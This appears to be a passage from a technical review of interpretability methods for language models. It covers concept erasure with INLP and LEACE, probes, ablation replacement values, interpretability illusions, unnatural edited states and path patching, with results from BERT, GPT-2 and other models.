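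BERT might use phrase boundaries only before the last layer. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing a property after one layer and running the remaining layers on the edited states. For masked words, erasing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small, and erasing phrase ends did the most damage at layer 6. This supports the idea that BERT uses phrase boundaries partway through the network, which an edit to the final state can't show. But it doesn't fully explain why the table shows no loss, because that result is for visible words.

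The two settings also gave different results for part of speech. Coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12 for masked words, but at layer 11 for visible words, where erasing it lowered accuracy by 41 points. For every property, erasing it from visible words improved the predictions at some layers. A study that uses only one of these settings can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

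Elazar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the layers after the edit to see whether the erased property came back. When they erased coarse part of speech from visible words at any of the first seven layers, classifiers on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in the upper layers, the gap was 17 to 46 points. For masked words, the information was instead harder to recover after early edits. After erasure at layer 2, classifiers on later layers reached only 33% to 42%, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common label.

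The strong recovery with visible words probably occurs because the word itself remains in the state. A model that can still identify "the" can use it to recover the label "determiner". INLP doesn't prevent this because it removes only what a linear classifier can use to predict the label directly.

One way to test for such recovery is to erase the property again at every layer, which *LEACE* introduces as concept scrubbing. The researcher fits an edit to the first layer's input and applies it, runs that layer on the edited states, fits a new edit to the layer's output, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting all the edits to a clean run would not be enough, because each edit changes the states that later layers produce.

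In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part of speech with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on linear information about part of speech somewhere, but it is less clear how much. An older erasure method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. In Pythia-6.9B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, above the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than one that uses no context, so scrubbing probably also damaged other parts of the calculation.

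### Smaller edits and smaller effects

INLP removes so many directions that it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the last-layer experiment with all three methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy on visible words after each edit, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Without any edit, accuracy was 94.12%.

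| Method | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% (4.67%) | 14.60% (4.86%) | 72.95% (90.21%) |
| Mean projection | 79.49% (93.98%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 86.87% (94.05%) |
| LEACE | 86.82% (93.71%) | 70.96% (94.01%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

The original finding for fine part of speech did not replicate with INLP. Removing random directions now did more damage than the erasure, so the experiment no longer showed that BERT used the property. The same happened with grammatical roles. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the differences from the 2020 results largely to random factors in INLP, which had to remove 765 directions for fine part of speech this time instead of 585.

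The random control may also have removed too much. For masked words, INLP's 738 directions for grammatical roles overlapped so much that they removed only 425 dimensions. Random directions rarely overlap, so 738 of them remove nearly the whole state. The repeated INLP results therefore don't show whether BERT uses these properties.

Mean projection and LEACE gave much clearer evidence. Erasing any of the three properties lowered accuracy more than random removal, which hardly changed it. Accuracy also returned to nearly 97% when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues put the correct labels back. The conclusion that BERT's last step uses part of speech therefore still holds, but the measured effect is much smaller. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers accuracy by 4 to 7 points instead of 32. The ranking also changed, with fine part of speech now mattering more than grammatical role. Results for masked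 words were similar, with a loss of 7 to 8 points for coarse part of speech.

The researchers did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable and they expected little from a more precise method where INLP had shown no effect. The new results come from single runs, although they report that trial repetitions gave similar figures.

After LEACE, BERT still outputs the right word 90% of the time, and anyone who knows the word can usually look up its part of speech, so most of the information must still be in the edited state. Choosing the token with the highest logit is a nonlinear step, so it can succeed even when no linear classifier can recover the part of speech. The smaller loss under LEACE therefore doesn't prove that part of speech is less important than it seemed. It measures how much BERT relied on the differences between the average states of nouns, verbs and other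 parts of speech. The larger loss under INLP includes that loss and a lot of unrelated damage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that imperfect erasure confounds causal claims.

### Two copies of the same information

Some researchers change a property without trying to erase it completely. They train a single classifier, called a probe, and edit the state until the probe's output changes. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) show in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* how this can miss information that the model uses.

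Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of an ambiguous sentence's grammatical structure, written as (1, 1) for one interpretation and (−1, −1) for the other. The probe uses only the second entry, while the model's later layers use only the first. Editing (1, 1) to change the probe's answer gives (1, −1). The model's prediction stays the same because the first entry is unchanged, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical structure. Rerunning the later layers doesn't prevent this mistake, since they still receive the copy they use.

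Tucker and colleagues looked for such duplication in the fourth layer of three versions of BERT. They split each 768-entry state into halves and estimated the mutual information between each half and a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Mutual information here is the amount by which knowing the half reduces uncertainty about the depth.

| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole state |
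|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained to predict masked words | 2.2 nats | 2.6 nats | 2.7 nats |
| Trained further to answer questions | 2.7 nats | 2.8 nats | 2.8 nats |
| Trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 nats | 2.7 nats | 2.8 nats |

In the original model, the amounts of information in the two halves add up to 4.8 nats, but the whole state holds only 2.7, so most of the information in one half is also in the other. These estimates come from a trained network. They show that a probe could ignore half of the state and lose little accuracy, but not which half the later layers read.

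Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the state from the probe at each training step. Because any one copy of the information is often missing, the probe learns to use all of them. Editing the state through this dropout probe changes every copy the probe has learned to use.

They tested this on ambiguous prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" They edited the state towards one reading, ran the later layers, and checked whether the answer shifted towards that reading. Edits made with ordinary probes had noisy or small effects in the question-answering model, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no evidence that the model used syntax. Edits made with dropout probes had much larger effects, which matched the chosen reading. The dropout probes were worse at predicting the grammatical tree, so better parsing can't explain their larger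 effects. Editing the states towards the correct reading also improved the model's answers on a separate set of prompts.

In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%. Both models gave the same judgement on every ambiguous prompt, so they may not have used the structure, though a dropout probe can still miss a copy of the information.

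Duplicate directions are mainly a problem for edits based on a single probe. In the example, mean projection would remove both copies because it removes the diagonal that joins (1, 1) and (−1, −1). LEACE removes every copy that a linear classifier could find. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that after a narrower edit, which removed one direction, a classifier could still read a binary property perfectly from the rest of the state. Removing two, four or eight directions at layer 24 still left the property readable, with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. The paper treats the weak effect of this ablation on the model's answers as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the model does not use the property.

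### Other tokens and later layers

Even completely erasing the information at one token leaves the states at other tokens unchanged. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT chooses between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". BERT must carry the grammatical number of "boy" to the position of the verb. They found that this happens between layers 3 and 8, and that most of the information travels through other tokens.

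Editing "boy" after layer 8 would probably be too late to affect the verb. Blocking the verb's attention to "boy" would leave most of the path for number information intact. BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, so removing directions fitted to nouns can leave the copy at the verb in place.

It can be hard to tell where the information survived. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, studied models that translate English into seven other languages. They took figurative idioms whose translations an automatic check had classed as paraphrases. They applied INLP to the idioms' tokens in layers 0 to 4 to erase the information that separates these idioms from figurative ones the model translates word for word. On average, this turned 27% to 40% of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations, depending on the language.

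Dankers and colleagues conclude from the remaining paraphrases that the models don't encode figurative meaning only linearly. That is plausible, but the surrounding words may also have resupplied the information, since the edit applied only to the idiom. Where the edit did produce word-for-word translations, general disruption may explain some of the effect, because erasing information about how common the idiom's words are did the same in 27% to 34% of cases.

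Erased information can return within one layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used LEACE to remove a measure of an object's spatial extent after a transformer's first layer, which reduced a linear probe's $R^2$ from 0.903 to about zero. After the next layer's attention, $R^2$ was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the clean run. The paper notes that this doesn't show whether the model restored the same representation or formed a different one.

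### What a frozen ablation cannot reveal

These experiments point to four places where information can survive. Researchers can check two of them without running the later layers.

| Where the information survives | How to look for it | Do the later layers have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Another direction in the edited state | Train a new linear classifier on that state | No |
| A nonlinear code in the edited state | Train a nonlinear classifier on that state | Not to find it, but to test whether the model uses it |
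| The state at another token | Edit that token as well and let attention respond | Yes |
| Clues from which later layers can work it out again | Train classifiers on later layers after the edit | Yes |

A frozen ablation can't show whether the model would recover the removed property from another token or recompute it from context, because both depend on how the later layers respond to the edit. It also can't show whether MLPs or attention heads use a nonlinear code for the property. If a second direction in the hidden state encodes the same property, a new classifier trained on the edited state can find it, but the ablation's effect on the output doesn't reveal it.

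Restoring the later components to their clean values may also put the erased property back, because those components computed their outputs from the unedited state. The final state can then contain the property even if the model could not have recovered it from the edited state. Skipping the later layers avoids this, but then no later layer can recover the property or use it in a further step.

### Bracket depth, readable but apparently unused

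A bracket-matching task makes it easier to separate readable information from information that a model uses, because the researcher knows exactly what a correct solution requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences such as ([{}]). To close a bracket, a model needs the type of the most recent open bracket. It could also track depth, the number of open brackets, which in this sequence runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A related quantity is the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs.

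Probes could partly read depth and distance from the hidden states, with predictions that correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance on ordinary test sequences. Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but removing eight random ones lowered it by 48.5.

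Attention gave a very different result. In the second layer, the head put about 98% or more of its weight on the matching open bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

They repeated the test with sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. In three of four trained models, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model also carried some of the information through its first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both connections. Blocking only one connection in that model would have greatly understated that connection's importance.

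The bracket results suggest that the models store depth and distance without using them, but Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last layer. By then, attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing depth there can test only whether the final readout depends on it.

When they removed the directions from the head's queries and keys instead, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how many directions they removed. They give no figures for random directions in this test, and the edits removed up to half of the 64 dimensions, so some of the fall may come from the size of the edit. They nonetheless conclude that these directions help determine where the head attends. The information may therefore matter earlier, when the model locates the bracket it has to close, even if it has almost no direct effect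 on the output.

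## Does the ablation put the model in a state it never reaches on real text?

Ablation usually puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text. The replacement may be a value that the component never produces, such as a vector of zeros. A frozen ablation also combines an edited early state with later outputs that the model computed from the unedited state. Both problems make it harder to draw conclusions about what the model does on ordinary text, but the mismatch between early and late values is less of a problem than it seems.

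### An edited state with unedited consequences

Suppose a researcher resample-ablates head 9.9 on the Mary and John prompt. The replacement is a natural value, because the head produced it on another prompt. But if the later layers stay frozen, the final state still contains what layers 10 and 11 wrote after head 9.9 copied "Mary".

No prompt can produce both the edited hidden states and the later layers' clean outputs if rerunning those layers would change their outputs. The later layers are a fixed function of the hidden states they receive, so a prompt that produced the edited states at every position would also produce the recomputed outputs. Choosing a more natural replacement doesn't remove this mismatch.

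The effect of the mismatch depends on what processes the combined state. In a fully frozen ablation with a fixed normalisation scale, only the output matrix processes it. That matrix is linear, so the change in a logit doesn't depend on what the other components contributed, even if the combined state never occurs on real text. Isolating one path also requires the mismatch, because rerunning the later layers would add effects from other paths.

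The mismatch can distort the result when a nonlinear operation takes a mixture of edited and clean activations as input. For example, when a researcher patches the path from "Mary" through head 9.9, the head compares an edited key with a query from the clean run, and the softmax may produce attention weights that no prompt would produce. Rerunning the final normalisation has a similar problem, because its scale depends on the length of a state that the model never reaches, and zero ablation tends to shorten that state.

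A recomputed ablation also creates a mismatch, starting at the edit. Head 9.9's output now comes from another prompt, while the other heads in its layer still carry information about Mary and John. Every later layer has to process this conflicting state, which may be unlike anything it processed in training. Rerunning the later layers therefore removes the mismatch between the edit and those layers' original outputs, but it makes more of the network process the conflict within the edited layer.

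### What each replacement value removes and adds

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. The inserted information can also contradict what the remaining components carry, and so produce later activations that never occurred in training. A researcher measuring a component's importance should count only the damage from deletion.

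| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including any constant offset | A value the component may never produce |
| Mean | Whatever varies between prompts | An average that may match no real output |
| Resample | Information about this prompt | Information about another prompt |
| Counterfactual (from a matched prompt, such as one with other names) | Only what differs between the two prompts | The matched prompt's version of it |
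| Optimal | Whatever varies between prompts | The constant that does the least damage |

The mean may not be a neutral replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 5 on 90% of prompts and 15 on the rest, and a later neuron fires when that output is above 5.5. The mean is 6, so mean ablation makes the neuron fire on every prompt, which is wrong 90% of the time. Setting the component to 5 would be wrong only 10% of the time. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) similarly don't expect the average of states from high-confidence and low-confidence answers to represent medium confidence, just as averaging the embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre".

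Resample ablation avoids artificial averages, but in the terms of Ahmad and colleagues it is still an uncontrolled dose, like zero and mean ablation.

Optimal ablation chooses the constant that preserves the model's predictions best:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ is set to $a$ and the later layers are rerun, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson search for $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

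On average over the prompts, this constant can't do more damage than zero or mean ablation, which also use constants. It can't do more than resample ablation either, because each resampled value, used as a constant across all the prompts, would do at least as much damage as $a^*$, so their average does too. Because $a^*$ contains no information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing.

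They compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. By their reasoning, the replacement value itself caused about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The choice of method also affected which components looked important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with only 0.590 for zero ablation.

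A small loss under optimal ablation doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the component. If "Mary" were the answer to every prompt in the test set, the best constant could encode "Mary", and a head that normally supplies the name would look dispensable. The search also runs with the later layers active, so it may select a value that helps them compensate. Nothing restricts the search to values that the component naturally produces, so optimal ablation can still put the model in an unnatural state, although it limits the resulting damage.

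Spoofing is a smaller problem when the later layers are frozen, because the replacement can't affect what those layers compute. For example, replacing a head's output with its output on a sentence about Anna may raise the logit for "Anna", but it can't make a later head attend to that name.

### An edit that works through an unused direction

Researchers often edit a single direction in a component's activation instead of replacing the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such an edit can change the output as intended even if the model never uses that direction to produce its answer. They call this an interpretability illusion.

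In a hypothetical activation with two coordinates, the first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on both prompts but the model would add three times its value to a logit if it were nonzero. Neither coordinate affects the logit on natural text.

Now patch A into B along the diagonal direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which means giving B the same amount of $u$ that A has.

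1. The states are $(1,0)$ for A and $(-1,0)$ for B. Their projections on $u$ are 0.71 and −0.71.
2. The difference is 1.41, and multiplying it by $u$ gives $(1,1)$.
3. Adding this to B gives $(0,1)$. The dormant coordinate has risen from 0 to 1, so the logit rises by 3.

| Edit to B | Resulting state | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the first coordinate | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Patch the second coordinate | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
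| Patch the diagonal | $(0,1)$ | +3 |
| Patch the whole activation | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Remove the diagonal | $(-0.5,0.5)$ | +1.5 |

Patching the diagonal turns variation that normally doesn't affect the model's output into a value the model never produces. The result can look like evidence that the model stores the difference between the prompts there and uses it. The last row shows that ablating a direction can have the same effect, so concept erasure has this problem too.

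MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 entries and its output has 768, so the output matrix ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation. Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusory direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They wanted the model to behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order, and so prefer the wrong one.

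Patching this direction reduced the margin between the two names by 46.7% on average. With the part that the output matrix maps to zero removed, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP activation increased the margin by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reversed the model's average preference, as did patching the whole state. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the name-copying heads' queries made little difference.

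Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices. Those weights can't have learned to store the order of the names, so finding a direction that works is weak evidence that the component stores the information.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these cases reflect the geometry of distributed representations, and that the proposed test can rule out directions everyone accepts as genuine.

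Their example is a small network from the original paper. It maps an input $x$ to three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output is $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the one that genuinely carries the signal. With $x=1$, patching that unit from a run with $x=5$ changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units also gives 5, but they count this as an illusion.

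Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the third unit by removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output. Patching along the remaining vector, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives only 1.8. Most of the effect is gone, so the test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

The result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Rescaling it to length one, as the original patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. Rescaling what remains of the supposedly illusory diagonal also gives 5. In this network, the test therefore flags both directions if the remaining vectors are not rescaled, and neither direction if they are. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can swap the roles of the directions. They argue that real models are different, because such a rotation would have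 to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success on the name task. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the margin can fall by half without changing the prediction, for example if the correct name's probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the model usually isn't that close to a tie. On a typical prompt, the correct name is about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the margin would reduce that ratio to about 6. This effect is substantial, and a few components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

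Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on recall of facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. That experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

Their own results nonetheless agree with the original ones about the name task. The residual-stream direction after layer 8 switched the prediction in about 70% of cases, and the MLP direction in about 4%. Much of the dispute is over whether "illusion" is the right word. An edit through a dormant direction shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it does so on natural prompts, which is what most researchers use ablation to find out.

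### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined how often edited states leave the natural range and when this matters. They found that states left this range under three common methods: adding the difference between two average states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and DAS.

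Replacing one neuron's activation with its value on another prompt can produce an unnatural state, even though the copied value is natural. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

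They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what the rest of the network computes. This happens if the change lies in a direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero. It can also happen if the change combines two values that never occur together naturally, but later layers use only the sign of one of them, so its size makes no difference.

Departures can be harmful, or "pernicious", in two ways. They can activate a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In one example, a network classifies a state as class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. For natural states, the third unit is

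$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) = 0$$

Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, to the class B state $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, which sets the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network now answers A, as intended, but entirely through a unit that no natural member of class A activates. The same edit to the other class B state, $(0,0,1,1)$, also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that class A does use. An edit that produces the intended answer can therefore work through the units class A normally uses on some inputs and not on others.

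An edit can also cause a dormant change in behaviour, which appears only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the edited state gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above 0.75. Natural states switch to the third class only at a higher value. Testing the edit only with context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A result that relies on a hidden pathway may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to control the output, but it is misleading as evidence that the model normally computes its answer this way. A fully frozen ablation can't activate a hidden pathway in the later layers, because they don't respond to the edit, but a partly frozen one can if the pathway runs through a component that the researcher didn't freeze.

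### Comparing an edit with natural variation

Kumaran and colleagues included a check for unnatural states in their study of how models report confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate how likely each answer was to be correct. Editing the hidden state at the newline after the answer changed the rating, while the same edits at the next token had almost no effect. If the edits worked only by disrupting the model, they should have changed the rating at both positions.

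They measured the disruption at layer 25 by computing the cosine similarity and the length ratio between each edited state and the clean one. They then computed the same two measures between natural states from 3,000 trials.

| Edit at the newline | Cosine with clean state | Natural range of cosines (5th–95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Weaker steering | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 |
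| Stronger steering | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 |

Steering here means adding a direction associated with high or low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe all these shifts as well within natural variation. That description fits mean ablation and weaker steering better than the stronger steering, which produces cosines below the natural range. The control position showed similar shifts, including under the stronger steering, which is good evidence against general disruption as the explanation.

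The check is less sensitive to a small unnatural change in one important direction. Two natural states usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, even when they come from different questions, so natural states have most of each vector in common. The control position doesn't rule out a hidden pathway either, since one could start at the newline but not at the next token.

Their swap experiment has a more specific control. They replaced the newline state with one from another question, where the model's confidence was either similar or very different. Both replacements introduce a state from the wrong question, so the extra change in the rating when confidence differs is evidence that the state carries information about confidence. But a state from real text can still conflict with the states around its new position, and measuring that position alone wouldn't reveal the conflict.

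### Why distance from natural states is not enough

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (which score a language model's responses), automates the check by measuring how far each patched activation lies from the average clean one. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. If the distance exceeds 2, the library labels the departure harmless when the patch has a small effect and pernicious when the effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores.

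Both steps are questionable. If a vector's $d$ entries vary independently, natural activations have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of $d$. With hundreds of entries, nearly all natural activations would therefore have a distance above 2, unless the library rescales the result. We also can't tell from a large effect whether the patch worked through a hidden pathway or the model's usual one.

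Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance measures on cases where they knew the answer. They planted extra pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an edit. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits depended on them.

In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying edits that succeeded through a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These edits tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small edits change the model's choice, while the model's own mechanism often required larger ones. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks.

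A test of the later layers worked better. It reruns the edited model while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin between the answers disappears. A large loss means the answer depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also compared combinations of neurons usually did better, but still failed on the pronoun task in Qwen.

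Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often real models have such pathways. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was in Qwen, when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main direction of variation in the states. DAS still found edits that changed whether a verb was singular or plural, and 49 of 154 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. These 49 are only candidates for such pathways, because nobody knows the true mechanism, and restricting the neurons may itself have triggered compensation in later layers.

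The low rate for standard edits suggests that individual neurons usually stay within their ranges, but it doesn't rule out unnatural combinations of neuron values. At the same threshold, the test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which some neurons were outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range.

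## When is it right to hold the later layers fixed?

Freezing the later layers is right when a researcher wants to measure what a component contributes along one path, rather than how well the model performs without it. When a researcher ablates GPT-2 small's three name-copying heads and reruns the later layers, other heads make up for most of the loss. Someone who used only this method could conclude that the three heads hardly matter. Wang and colleagues found them by measuring direct effects with the later layers frozen, which keeps the backup heads from compensating.

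Rerunning the later layers after an ablation also changes what they compute, so the mechanism a researcher finds may not be the one that produced the original answer.

Many components affect the answer only through later ones, and freezing all the later layers hides these effects. Researchers therefore often freeze part of the network and recompute the rest.

### Path patching

Path patching measures how much one component, the sender, affects the output through another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as senders. The receiver was either the final hidden state or the query, key or value input of one or more later heads. The method takes four forward passes, using the original prompt and a version of it with three unrelated names.

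| Pass | Prompt | What the researcher sets | What the model computes | What the researcher saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Altered | Nothing | Everything | The sender's output |
| B | Original | Nothing | Everything | Every head's output |
| C | Original | The sender to its value from A, all other heads to their values from B | MLPs and normalisation | The receiver's input |
| D | Original | The receiver's input to its value from C | Everything else | The logits |

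Pass C holds every other head at its clean output, so the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. In pass D, the sender has its normal output again, and the model's output changes only because of the change in the receiver. If the receiver is the final hidden state, only the normalisation and the output matrix come after it.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the name-copying heads by using the final state as the receiver. They then made the queries of those heads the receiver and tried each earlier head as the sender. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 lowered the margin through this route, although none of the four had been among the heads with the largest direct effects. Patching all four together made the name-copying heads attend more to the first "John". Repeating the step led to heads that detect the repeated name,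 and then to heads that give those detectors information about the previous word. An ablation with everything frozen would have revealed only the last link in this chain. Recomputed ablations could have shown that earlier heads matter, but not which heads they act through.

Freezing prevents compensation only between the sender and the receiver. In pass D the later heads run again, so when the receivers are the queries of the name-copying heads, backup heads can still make up for some of the damage.

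Wang and colleagues switched to recomputed interventions to find out what information the four heads carry. They took the heads' outputs from altered prompts, pasted them into the original run and recomputed everything after the heads. The heads carried two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first occurs. Reversing the position signal changed the average margin from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both changed it to −3.16, so "John" now scored higher than "Mary" by almost as much as "Mary" had led in the original run.

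Path patching supports the claim that head 8.6 influences the answer by changing where the name-copying heads attend. To claim that the model needs head 8.6, a researcher still has to ablate it and rerun everything after it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to test a whole hypothesis about which routes matter. They feed a different text into every route that the hypothesis calls unimportant and check whether the output stays the same. One layer can lie on both kinds of route, so each route gets its own copy of it. If two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ each add their output to the residual stream, the final state is

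$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a clean run, all four copies of $x$ are the original prompt. To test whether the first layer's output affects the second layer, a researcher changes only $x_3$ to another text. The second layer then receives the first layer's output on that text, while the final state still receives the first layer's output on the original prompt.

They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the standard account, given a text such as "Aunt Sally ... Aunt", a first-layer head marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", and a second-layer head uses that mark to find "Sally" and copy it. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every token, and 0% if it treats all routes through the two induction heads as unimportant. The routes in the standard account scored only 28.2%. The score rose to 73.5%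 when they added routes that let the heads use several recent words and let one of them copy words likely to recur.

A high score shows that the chosen routes are sufficient on the tested texts, but the model may use others too. If five identical voters decide by majority, any three are enough to reproduce every result, even though all five vote. To look for duplicate routes, a researcher can disable the chosen ones, leave the others running, and see whether the model still succeeds.

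Testing every connection in GPT-2 small individually would take around 10,000 forward passes, one per connection (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). Gradient methods estimate all the effects in a few passes, but they introduce errors. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines these estimates for patching whole hidden states and gets close to the true effect by taking gradients halfway between the starting state and the patched-in state. The usual method takes the gradient at the starting state. On the paper's "mirrored" sets of examples, its error is about twice as large as that of the halfway gradient and in the opposite direction.

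### Which layers pass on a fact?

Freezing can also show which later components carry an earlier state's influence. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. Then they restored one hidden state to its clean value, recomputed everything after it, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

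Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Like Vig and colleagues, they call this an indirect effect, although the later layers can still change in response to the restored state.

The recovery shows that the state matters, but it doesn't show which later components pass on its influence. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their values from the noisy run. They used the noisy values because clean MLP outputs could restore the answer by themselves.

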